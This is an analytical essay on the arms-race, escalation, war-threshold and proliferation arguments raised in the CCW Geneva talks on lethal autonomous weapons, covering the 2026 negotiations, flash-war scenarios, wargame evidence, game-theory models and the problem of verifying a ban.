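# Arms race, escalation and proliferation risks in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

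## The Geneva talks and the security risks raised in them

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. Since 2014 its member states have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can find, choose and attack targets without human intervention. Most of the discussion has concerned international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how wars may be fought and requires, among other things, that attackers distinguish soldiers from civilians. Some states and experts have also worried that these weapons could make war more likely or harder to contain. They warn that automated systems could escalate a crisis before anyone can intervene, that governments could find it easier to start a war, that rivals could enter an arms race, and that the weapons could spread to armed groups.

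### A humanitarian treaty that works by consensus

The convention's full title refers to weapons that states may deem "Excessively Injurious or to Have Indiscriminate Effects". Both tests concern a weapon's effects on the people it hits. The first is whether it causes suffering beyond any military need, and the second is whether its user can confine it to military targets. The convention is a framework, and the bans and restrictions are in its five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States agreed the laser protocol to protect soldiers' eyesight rather than to keep the balance of power stable. A delegate who wants to discuss arms races in this forum therefore has to raise a subject that the convention's tests do not cover.

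The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of the 128 objects. A state that dislikes a protocol can therefore stop everyone else from adopting it, as well as decline to join it. Critics call the rule a *de facto* veto. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) notes that the most recent protocol dates from 2003. It also reports that on 29 October 2026, in a UN General Assembly committee that decides by majority, 163 countries backed a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. Nine abstained and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Three weeks later in Geneva, where consensus was required, the supporters could not get the word "negotiate" into the decision.

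Some states that do not use the consensus rule to block proposals also defend it. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, India valued the CCW for bringing the major military powers together with a wider membership. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject to another forum. The major powers' participation matters especially for the security risks, because a limit on an arms race does little if one of the competing states has not signed. A humanitarian ban may do some good even without the largest arms producers, because it protects people from the states that join.

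### What counts as an autonomous weapon

For years the parties had no agreed description of what they were discussing. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all CCW states and has handled the subject since 2017, eventually produced one. Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS, as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under the draft, a system still counts if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. It also counts if its users employ it only to damage objects or to injure, so the word "lethal" is a little misleading.

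By September 2026 the wording depended on the phrase "is capable of". On the last day of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, put on record that members understood the phrase to refer to what a system can do, not its intended purpose or primary function, according to a United Nations transcript. The Group had considered wording based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted it.

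Suppose a unit launches a drone over a valley with the instruction to attack tanks. The software searches, selects one vehicle and dives. This drone fits the characterisation because the software, not a person, selected the particular tank. A drone does not fit it if a pilot watches the video, picks the vehicle and fires, and the drone has no mode for doing those things alone.

The boundary is less clear when soldiers spot a particular tank column and send munitions that navigate to it on their own. In den Bosch distinguished between a specific group of targets, which the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, and a class of targets, from which the system chooses. His distinction seems to allow excluding weapons aimed at such a column. States could still disagree about munitions that then coordinate which vehicle each will hit.

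The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and attends the talks, wanted to keep the definition broad. In an August working paper, ICRC (2026) called the version in the July draft workable and urged states not to narrow it. Türkiye, however, stated for the record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and open to later change.

### From expert meetings to agreed elements

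In November 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. It took place in May 2014, and two more followed, in April 2015 and April 2016. Participants could discuss the issue at these meetings but could not make decisions. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference, where the parties held their five-yearly review of the treaty, created the GGE, which first met in November 2017.

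Much of the later disagreement was about what the talks should produce. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options discussed in one of the earlier rounds: a binding treaty within the CCW, a non-binding document, a clarification of how existing law applies, a mixture of prohibitions and regulations derived from IHL, and no further legal measures.

The 2023 mandate sidestepped this dispute. The parties told the Group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and to do so "without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of that year's CCW meeting. An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so a government that opposed a treaty could help to draft the elements without conceding that a treaty would follow. The parties hoped that the Group would finish before the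 end of 2025, but it needed the full three years and thirty days of formal meetings. In den Bosch supplied a draft, known as the rolling text, in 2024 and revised it as states reacted.

Supporters of a treaty tried to make that draft the starting point for negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was already a sufficient basis for negotiating, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, as the title indicates, it had more than 70 supporters.

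The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after negotiations that ran into the night. In den Bosch called the elements "a monumental result", but Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The Group had never before agreed on so much, and it reached agreement partly by deleting text that some members would not accept. It recommended that the Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide, again by consensus, how the work should continue.

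### Two more years, and no decision on legal force

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, with three broad positions in play.

Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed a negotiating mandate in October as chair of the committee responsible. It provided for fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end, which would have legally bound the states that joined. A cross-regional group of seven countries wanted the draft already in 2027. At the conference's mid-point, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots gave its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

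The United States and Russia wanted neither a treaty nor a commitment to negotiate one. Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions, expert subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about national practice, to work out how existing IHL applies.

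Britain, France and Germany took differing positions between these camps. France said in September that the new mandate could be for negotiations, but offered to work on any version that could win consensus. Germany had leaned the same way. It and France are both listed as sponsors of a working paper that Brazil and others filed in November 2025, which is apparently the same appeal to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Britain filed its own paper. In September it asked for a mandate that built on the Group's results and kept the consensus intact, but did not call for negotiations.

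The conference began with Russia blocking the agenda on the Monday. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through its last hours. He favours a treaty and judges the outcome harshly, but his record of the drafts is useful even to readers who disagree with him. On Friday afternoon the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol". Later drafts changed this to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". Both had been removed by half past three, and in the early hours of 21 November the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

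The work is to take two years. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reported that it remains open whether the result will be binding, and any state can still block a binding version at the end. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, welcomed a significant step forward. This optimism is partly justified, since states have now agreed to draft an instrument rather than just its elements. But the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" took the majority a night's work, and Russia evidently thought the difference was worth the effort.

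In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni also said the drafting should settle which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states may keep but regulate. That is a humanitarian question, and an answer to it need not address any of the four security risks.

### Four risks that can occur separately

Speakers often mention arms races, escalation and proliferation together, and each risk can increase the others. But they have different causes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. For example, two states, A and B, might dispute a stretch of river, with soldiers on both banks.

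Unintended escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that no responsible leader chose. In a hypothetical case, states A and B have both had armed autonomous drones on patrol for years, and both governments want to avoid fighting. High wind carries one of A's drones across the river between them. B's system shoots it down, A's remaining drones fire on the launcher, and B's drones return fire. Several posts are burning before an officer on either side has read the first alert. This kind of escalation, in which opposing automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, is called a flash war. In this case, neither state acquired new weapons or transferred any to others, and neither government decided that it had less to lose by fighting.

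The threshold for war is the level of political, human and material loss that a government must be ready to accept before it uses force. A's cabinet has long wanted a post on the far bank but would never risk two hundred soldiers for it. With autonomous weapons it risks only machines, so it orders the attack, and the weapons do exactly what their commanders intended. This could happen even if B had no autonomous weapons. Better software or a hotline between the two armies could have prevented the accident with the stray drone, but neither would prevent a deliberate attack.

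In an arms race, each state acquires weapons mainly because its rivals do or may do so. This can happen without any fighting. For example, even after a dispute between states A and B cools, A may order a thousand drones because it has seen B's. B then orders two thousand in response, and A cuts short its testing to catch up. If A had bought the same thousand drones to replace ageing artillery, regardless of what B had, its arsenal would have grown just as much, but the purchase would not have been part of an arms race.

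Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to more states or to non-state actors such as militias and criminal networks. For example, an armed group might steal drones from a state's depot or load copied targeting software onto commercial drones. Either would be proliferation even if no state had added to its arsenal or attacked another. Proliferation and arms racing overlap when a state buys its first autonomous weapons because a neighbour has them, since that state is both joining a race and adding to the spread.

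In the first two versions, every missile might hit a soldier or a launcher without harming any civilians. The attack across the river may still break the separate rules on when a state may use force at all, but each strike could comply with IHL. For this reason, the security arguments have always fit poorly in a humanitarian forum.

Security risks have still come up in the talks in several ways. Pakistan has argued there for years that autonomous weapons would make war easier to start and set off an arms race. In September 2026, Austria called for fast negotiations partly because of the weapons' "fundamental impact on peace and security". The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied accidents and unintended risk, academics have spoken as invited experts since the informal meetings, and Stop Killer Robots includes an arms race and a lower threshold for war among its objections.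 But these subjects are a minor part of the programme. The side events listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, for the GGE's two sessions in 2026 included UNIDIR workshops that applied IHL to battlefield scenarios, a presentation by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on military procurement, and Stop Killer Robots events on humanitarian concerns and on investors. None of the listed titles mentions escalation, the threshold for war, an arms race or proliferation.

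## Escalation at machine speed and a lower threshold for war

On 11 April 2016, the opening day of the third informal meeting, UNIDIR held a lunchtime side event on escalation risks that delegates had hardly discussed. The invitation, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), noted that talk of risk had so far concerned the legal and ethical problems of weapons that work as intended. One speaker, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called his talk "Flash War", after the flash crashes in financial markets, in which trading programs react to each other and prices collapse before anyone can step in.

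### How two systems could start a fight

Altmann and Sauer (2017) set out the argument in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, as part of a case for banning the weapons. The argument has four premises: nobody can test rival systems against each other, the systems react faster than people can intervene, their actions can commit the states that own them, and no outside authority can halt the exchange.

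An army can test its drones against each other but not against a rival's, because the rival keeps its software secret and may change it overnight. According to the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, the events that follow when two rival systems meet "could never be trained, tested, nor truly foreseen". That is probably too strong, because intelligence services learn something about a rival's weapons, and an army does not have to predict every move to judge whether an exchange would die out. But it would still have to guess what the rival's software treats as an attack, and most of the danger comes from that uncertainty.

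Altmann and Sauer accept that in some situations a force can tolerate a few seconds of communication delay and a few minutes of thought, but not when two swarms are close together in a crisis. If one side fires first, the other may lose its drones before it has used them, so the control software has a fraction of a second to evade or shoot back. A glint of sun that resembles a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could be enough to trigger a response.

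History suggests that governments cannot easily disown a shot, even one that nobody in the capital ordered, so the actions of an autonomous weapon could still escalate a conflict. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes how Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, nearly triggering American strikes on the island's air defences. President Kennedy held back, but said that the United States should destroy the missile sites if they fired on more planes.

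Stock markets have an authority that can interrupt automated systems reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010, share indices in New York collapsed, with high-speed trading programs playing an essential part, until "circuit breakers" suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer also cite a less harmful case from 2011, in which the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other for weeks and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers noticed. In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre pointed out that battlefields have no circuit breakers, and no body has the power to impose them on two hostile states.

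The market cases are good evidence that two programs can together produce a result neither owner wanted, but weaker evidence of how often weapons would do so. Trading programs deal with each other all day, so even a rare kind of interaction has many chances to occur, while armed drones on a border may seldom meet. Drones also run out of ammunition. But a military clash would be harder to reverse than a market failure, because an exchange can reopen the next morning at a sensible price, while a government cannot undo the deaths of its soldiers.

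### From a lunchtime panel to a theory of accidents

The delegates had some introduction to the subject before 2016. Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) had raised the question of strategic stability in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a primer written for them. Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms against each other.

At the panel, John Borrie of UNIDIR spoke about unintentional risks, which he defined as those that arise when the weapons do not behave as their designers and operators intended (Borrie, 2016, *Unintentional risks*). He asked whether anyone had mapped these risks systematically, and whether "meaningful human control", a phrase that delegates mostly used in arguments about law, also concerned safety. Heather Roff spoke about new combinations of emerging technologies, and Wendell Wallach about possible ways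 forward.

A participant in that week's meeting described the wider debate in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016). Scharre's example there was a night in September 1983 when the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, felt that the alarm was false and reported it as such. He was right. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. The case illustrates what a person can contribute in a few minutes that a system with authority to fire would leave out, although it involved no autonomous weapon and is not evidence of how one would behave.

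UNIDIR took Borrie's questions further in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The paper draws on Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts have so many connections that operators may be unable to tell which part has failed. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for instance, operators disbelieved some instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between parts, so trouble in one passes straight to the next.

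UNIDIR expected autonomous weapons to have both properties. Software that learns from data would add to the complexity, because even its operators do not fully understand what it has learned. A human supervisor would not be a dependable remedy. Research on aircraft autopilots suggests that people who oversee automation lose track of what it is doing, and then have to intervene at the worst moment.

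Some organisations, such as aircraft-carrier crews and air-traffic controllers, have nevertheless run dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents. A rival school of thought, high reliability theory, attributes this to their training and constant attention to possible failures. UNIDIR doubted that armies could achieve the same record with weapons that operate largely apart from people. Air-traffic controllers also don't face an opponent trying to cause a collision, whereas an enemy will jam and deceive an autonomous weapon. A commander may also switch off the radio link to preserve surprise, even though it is the only way to recall the weapon.

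Perrow wrote about installations designed as a whole. In a flash war, two rivals' weapons would form one tightly coupled system as soon as they met, although nobody had designed it or could inspect both halves. His theory therefore fits rather well, but it gives no accident rate, and an accident that is bound to happen at some point need not escalate. Most of UNIDIR's paper concerns weapons that kill their own side or civilians, and it lists unintended escalation as only one possible outcome. The paper recommended that the CCW at least include accidents in its talks, while conceding that this might not solve anything.

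### Three hundred responses in ten minutes

Autonomous systems could exchange fire many times before a person can stop them. In an invented example, A and B again have such systems on opposite banks of the river. A's system mistakes a flash of sunlight for a launch and fires two seconds later. B's system fires back two seconds after that, and the exchange continues at this pace. If an officer needs ten minutes to find out what has happened and order a stop, the systems will have fired 300 times by then, 150 on each side. Even if the officer needs only one minute, they will have fired 30 times.

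A cap on engagements limits escalation more than a quicker officer does. Suppose each system may carry out three engagements before a person must renew its permission. The exchange ends after at most six responses, twelve seconds after the false alarm. In this example the cap works even if only A adopts it, because B's system responds to A's third shot and then has nothing left to respond to.

Experts who played a tabletop wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution similarly concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols for drones and unmanned vessels even if China refused them or cheated, Breaking Defense reported. A state can install a circuit breaker in its own weapons, so the lack of an outside authority matters less than the comparison with stock exchanges suggests. But a real fourth attack would then meet no automatic defence. A commander who fears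 a rival's faster systems will want a high cap or none, even though limits on the number and duration of engagements have appeared in the Geneva drafts.

The figure of 300 also assumes that every response provokes another. If each response had a nine-in-ten chance of provoking the next, the average exchange would end after ten responses. Engineers could lower that chance, for example by programming a system not to treat the destruction of a drone that strayed over the border as an attack. Each government would still have to trust that the other had done something similar.

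### Whether leaders would still decide

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that it amounts to war, because governments decide whether to go to war. A president who learns that two drone patrols have destroyed each other can telephone the other capital, and has good reason to if neither side wanted a fight.

The Cold War partly supports the sceptic. Both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack several times, once because somebody had fed a training tape into the warning system, and each time people checked and held back. Altmann and Sauer point out that they had time to check. Bombers and cruise missiles needed hours to arrive, and ballistic missiles between 10 and 30 minutes. In the river example, people start checking just as early, but the shooting begins before they can finish. Leaders still decide what to do, but only after people have died and each public is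 convinced that the other side fired first. CNAS (2021) adds that people might lose control of escalation, and that wars could become much harder to end.

How much room leaders have to hold back also depends on what they could lose by waiting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government will be more willing to treat a burning border post as an accident if it is sure it could retaliate than if it thinks the drones may be coming for its missile submarines.

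This leaves a narrower claim than the term "flash war" implies. Machines could cause a bloody incident that nobody ordered, and leaders would then have to prevent a war under worse conditions than Petrov faced. The argument also applies only when both sides have such weapons, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge.

The most direct experimental evidence comes from a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players could use AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to signal resolve. That complicates the sceptic's objection, because leaders may hand over control deliberately, as a threat, and then face the consequences of what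 the systems do. Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

The study was exploratory, and RAND recommended further games. A single game can show that experts find a path to escalation plausible, but not how likely that path is. Game designers also have to decide how the imaginary machines behave, because they have no real rival systems to use.

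*Human vs. Machine* (2024) tested AI in a different role, comparing 107 national security experts with simulated players run by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The comparison is relevant to whether a commander should take a model's advice, but only indirectly to drones that return each other's fire. In September 2026, an article in War on the Rocks still called for a scientific programme of wargames with AI players to "move beyond anecdote".

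### Fewer soldiers at risk

The argument that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war is largely that voters and parliaments hold leaders responsible for soldiers' deaths, so leaders may be more willing to fight when fewer soldiers are at risk. This argument applies even if the weapons don't malfunction or speed up the fighting. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that machine learning already allows machines to replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. They expect states of similar strength to fight more "low intensity" conflicts, any of which might grow into a wider war.

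Altmann and Sauer think the effect is strongest in democracies, and they add two reasons for a government to attack. Small drones are cheap, and a large swarm is hard to defend against, which rewards whoever strikes first. They admit that none of these factors is radically new by itself, and that a weapon's low price does not necessarily make its owner more likely to use it, but they worry about the factors in combination.

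At the 2016 CCW meeting, on the day of the UNIDIR panel, Sri Lanka said that autonomous weapons threatened peace and security, could proliferate and would lower the threshold for warfare, according to *Seeking action on autonomous weapons* (Acheson, 2016), written for a disarmament campaign. Afghanistan and Pakistan also raised the concern about the threshold at the same meeting. That October, Pakistan's delegate, Usman Jadoon, warned the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, of a lower threshold for going to war and of terrorists obtaining the weapons. He also repeated Pakistan's call for a ban, according to the United Nations' *Calling for Norms to Stymie Cyberattacks*.

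The participant who wrote in Ethics & International Affairs conceded that the physical risk to the attacker falls, but argued that the economic and strategic risks remain, so the effect on the threshold "remains to be proved". He also complained that delegates who spoke of the threshold or of arms races offered no precise scenario. Both criticisms have some merit. Sending robots instead of soldiers does little to reduce the danger of attacking a nuclear-armed neighbour. The argument that autonomous weapons lower the threshold is more persuasive where the risk to soldiers' lives was the main thing holding a government back, as with A's cabinet and the post on the far bank.

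He also objected that the concern is not specific to autonomous weapons. The pilot of a remotely operated drone is already out of danger, and UNIDIR (2023) warned that such drones may lower political thresholds by making force look less risky to the state that uses it. Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which American presidents, officials and members of the public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. These findings support the claim that states use force more readily when their own personnel are safer. They also mean that much of this change has already happened and a ban on autonomous weapons would not reverse it.

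Autonomy could still lower the threshold for war. Remote drones need a pilot and a radio link that an enemy can jam, which limits how many a state can use against a capable opponent. They also mainly replace aircrew. A government still needs infantry to take and hold territory, and autonomous ground systems might one day spare those soldiers' lives.

### Losing a machine and losing a crew

Drones may make attacks more frequent but each incident less dangerous. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone", and the United States replied with a cyberattack.

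These cases differ in more than the presence of a crew, so Lin-Greenberg designed wargames that varied only this. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

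All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams chose measures such as a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one of their players said. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever they lost, there was a 1 in 35 chance that those three would all be assigned to the crewed games. Seven games are too few for statistical inference, so Lin-Greenberg relies more on the discussions and on a survey of 158 American officers, who chose from five responses to a similar incident. They too favoured milder retaliation for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

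The players were all on the American side and faced a written scenario with no live opponent. They were military planners, who may care less about public opinion than elected leaders do. The drones had remote pilots, and a government might react differently to losing an autonomous weapon, though it is hard to see why that would cause more anger than losing a Predator.

The results apply best to encounters in which only machines are lost. If A's drones kill the garrison on the far bank, B has lost people, and its leaders are in the position of the three teams that chose strikes. The other four teams also consisted of people, who decided on restraint during half an hour of discussion. In a flash war, the software would have responded hundreds of times before that discussion ended, and it would have held back after losing a drone only if somebody had programmed it to.

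In a February 2026 talk summarised in *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026), Lin-Greenberg said that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations but make each one less likely to escalate, so conflicts become more frequent and generally less intense. In a further wargame, he found that leaders who expect no retaliation may also shoot down more of a rival's drones.

Whether this leads to more large wars or fewer depends on the size of each effect. To use invented figures, if drones tripled the number of confrontations and halved the chance that each would grow into a large war, there would be 50 percent more such wars. If drones doubled the number of confrontations and cut the chance to a third, there would be a third fewer. Lin-Greenberg's research indicates the direction of each effect for remotely piloted drones, but not its size, and weapons that choose their own targets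 could change both.

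## Arms racing and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups

Flash wars and easier attacks become possible only once states own autonomous weapons. The arms-race argument concerns why states acquire them. They may be responding mainly to rivals, or they may have their own reasons, which is ordinary modernisation. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what state A would have bought if its rival, state B, had bought less. If A would have bought the same amount, it is modernising, however large the purchase. If A reacts to B but B does not react to A, A is building up its forces, but the two are not in an arms race.

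Outsiders cannot observe what a government would have done without an arms race, so they rely on signs such as the timing of weapons orders and the reasons officials give. The most worrying sign would be a state cutting its testing short to field weapons first, because it would not yet know how they behave.

### Two games with different remedies

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to field autonomous weapons or hold back. The invented numbers below show how much each state values each outcome, with A's value first.

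| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only A fields | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Only B fields | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both field | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, state A does better by fielding autonomous weapons, regardless of what state B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if B fields them. B reasons the same way, so both field the weapons and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Promises do not help, because A would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that B would keep its own. Restraint would become the better choice if fielding the weapons reliably brought a penalty of more than one point, for instance through sanctions. If violators had only an even chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed two points.

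The stag hunt swaps the two best outcomes. A now prefers mutual restraint to an advantage over B, perhaps because it fears that its own weapons will malfunction or end up with militias. But if B fields autonomous weapons, A would still rather field them too. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A, and fielding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. Reassurance may therefore be enough in this game, and even a declaration without legal force could work, since neither state wants to break it as long as it expects the other to comply. France and Germany proposed a political declaration and a code of conduct in Geneva in 2017, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), an account of that year's talks for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

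Fear of a flash war does not necessarily turn the first game into the second. A flash war requires both sides to have the weapons, so the risk of one lowers the value of the outcome in which both field them. If that value fell from 2 to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, A would back down once B had fielded, because backing down would give A 1 instead of 0. But A's best outcome would still be to field alone. Each state would then have a reason to field first and leave the other to back down, so warnings about escalation could even speed up a race.

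### What an inspector could check

Penalties and reassurance both depend on finding out what the other state has done. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may have the same airframe, camera and warhead, and differ only in software. *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* (Boulanin 2016) describes autonomy as a function that states can add to many weapon systems and networks, not a particular kind of weapon. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot show what a drone will do when its radio link fails. An inspector who reads a drone's code cannot know whether the army will replace it the next day. State A could therefore comply fully with a ban, keep a large fleet of piloted drones and convert them in a crisis. If B knows this, even a stag hunt may end with both states arming, because B's confidence in A can easily drop below one half.

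Whether a state gains by cheating also depends on how long it can hide the violation. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and B holds back until it discovers that A has fielded autonomous weapons, then fields its own permanently. A gains one point for every year that B does not notice and loses one for every year afterwards. If A's government looks ten years ahead, it gains overall from cheating that stays hidden for more than five.

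At the 2017 talks, two invited experts said that states could verify a ban in cooperation with industry, much as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical inspectors also deal with materials that have civilian uses, so dual use alone does not make verification impossible. But the comparison is limited, because a chemical weapons plant needs equipment and ingredients and may leave residues, while an army can copy software without leaving any such trace.

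Inspectors could examine attacks instead of weapons. Armies would keep records of who approved each target and open them after an alleged violation. The records might expose a cheat, but they would not prevent a sudden conversion to autonomous operation, and an army at war would be reluctant to hand them over. A drone's behaviour is ambiguous evidence too. If it keeps attacking through heavy jamming, it may be autonomous, or a pilot may be steering it through a fibre-optic cable.

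### Why campaigners wanted limits early

The best-known case for acting early is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which researchers in AI and robotics announced at an AI conference that July. Stop Killer Robots counted signatures from 3,037 researchers in the field and more than 17,000 other people by January 2016. The signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They did not object to cruise missiles, or to remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions.

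In a 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare or costly raw materials, so the researchers expected that every significant military power could mass-produce them. They warned that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach the black market, terrorists and warlords.

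The signatories were well qualified to judge the technology, and their forecast that such weapons would be feasible within years, not decades, has held up. They had less authority on how governments would respond. Calling an arms race "virtually inevitable" assumes something like the prisoner's dilemma, in which no state can risk holding back once another has fielded the weapons. But if the temptation is that strong, members of a treaty will feel it too, and the letter did not explain how a ban would keep them from breaking it.

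A state gives up less by agreeing to a limit before it has built the factories or trained the units, and it has fewer generals and companies to overrule. Wareham's campaign pointed to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned them pre-emptively.

Several governments reasoned the same way. Sri Lanka and Pakistan warned of the security risks in 2016. At the GGE's first session in November 2017, Uganda and Pakistan raised concerns about proliferation and a potential arms race. Chile, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, supported a moratorium until states could agree on a wider ban.

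By March 2026 the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, feared that the chance to agree on rules would be lost. He told Reuters, "We will be overtaken by technological developments" (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

### The case against holding back

A government that opposes new limits can argue that it would be the state left with 1 point, because its courts, parliament and newspapers would hold it to a ban while a more secretive rival could hide a violation in a routine software update. The rival would also still have access to the technology, since research that helps cars recognise pedestrians also helps munitions recognise tanks.

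A state that accepted a ban would also give up military advantages. Boulanin lists several that planners expect from autonomy: smaller and faster machines, fewer personnel, less need for radio bandwidth, and the ability to operate where people cannot control a weapon. An army whose drones fail when jammed may have to send soldiers instead. Opponents of a ban add that a weapon that aims better than a frightened conscript could spare civilians, so a ban might lead to more deaths on both sides.

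In 2017 the United States and Britain said it was "too early" to support a ban on autonomous weapons, and Israel pointed to the weapons' "futuristic nature". These arguments are much weaker now that armies use AI in combat. According to Le Poidevin, the United States and Russia instead argue that existing law is enough.

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied to the argument about cheating in Cussins (2017), *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*. He said the ban on biological weapons created such a stigma that there are almost no attacks with them today, even though some states broke the treaty. The example shows that an imperfect ban can be worth having. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining that treaty, which is the kind of cheating that opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons fear. Germs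 also make poor weapons for most armies, since they act slowly and may infect the attacker's own troops. Drones destroy tanks every day, so the temptation to use them despite a stigma would be much stronger.

The experts on the 2017 technology panel generally agreed that a ban would not interfere with other uses of the technology, because it could forbid certain weapons without restricting research. This weakens the dual-use argument against a ban, but a rival could still rebuild the banned weapons quickly.

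The humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons depends on performance that its supporters have not demonstrated under battlefield conditions. When a panellist predicted fewer civilian casualties, Egypt and Sierra Leone questioned the claim. A rule requiring human approval of each target would give up the humanitarian benefit only where no person could supervise the weapon.

### What the budgets of 2026 show

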